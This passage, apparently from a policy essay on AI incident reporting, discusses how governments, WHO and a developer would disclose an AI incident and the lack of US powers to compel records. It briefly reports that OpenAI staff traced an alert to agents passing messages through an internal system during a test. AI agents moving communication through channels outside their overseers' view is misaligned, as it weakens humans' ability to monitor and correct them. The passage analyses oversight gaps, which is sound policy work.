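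All this depends on the American government answering, and it currently has no comprehensive AI law that would let it make a developer search its records. China and Tanzania had a clear duty to answer WHO, but their replies left out the most important facts. OpenAI was also an unusually easy case, since it admitted its role the day after discovering it. If a developer had denied everything, the office could have sent governments Hugging Face's evidence alongside the denial, as WHO did over Irkutsk, but it could not have inspected the logs.

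These rules also would not have revealed the first signals in May, when apparently only OpenAI's staff had seen them. For that, the company would have needed a duty to report near misses, and its employees would have had to recognise one. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the alert, traced it to agents passing messages through an internal system, and advised that there was no need to stop the test.
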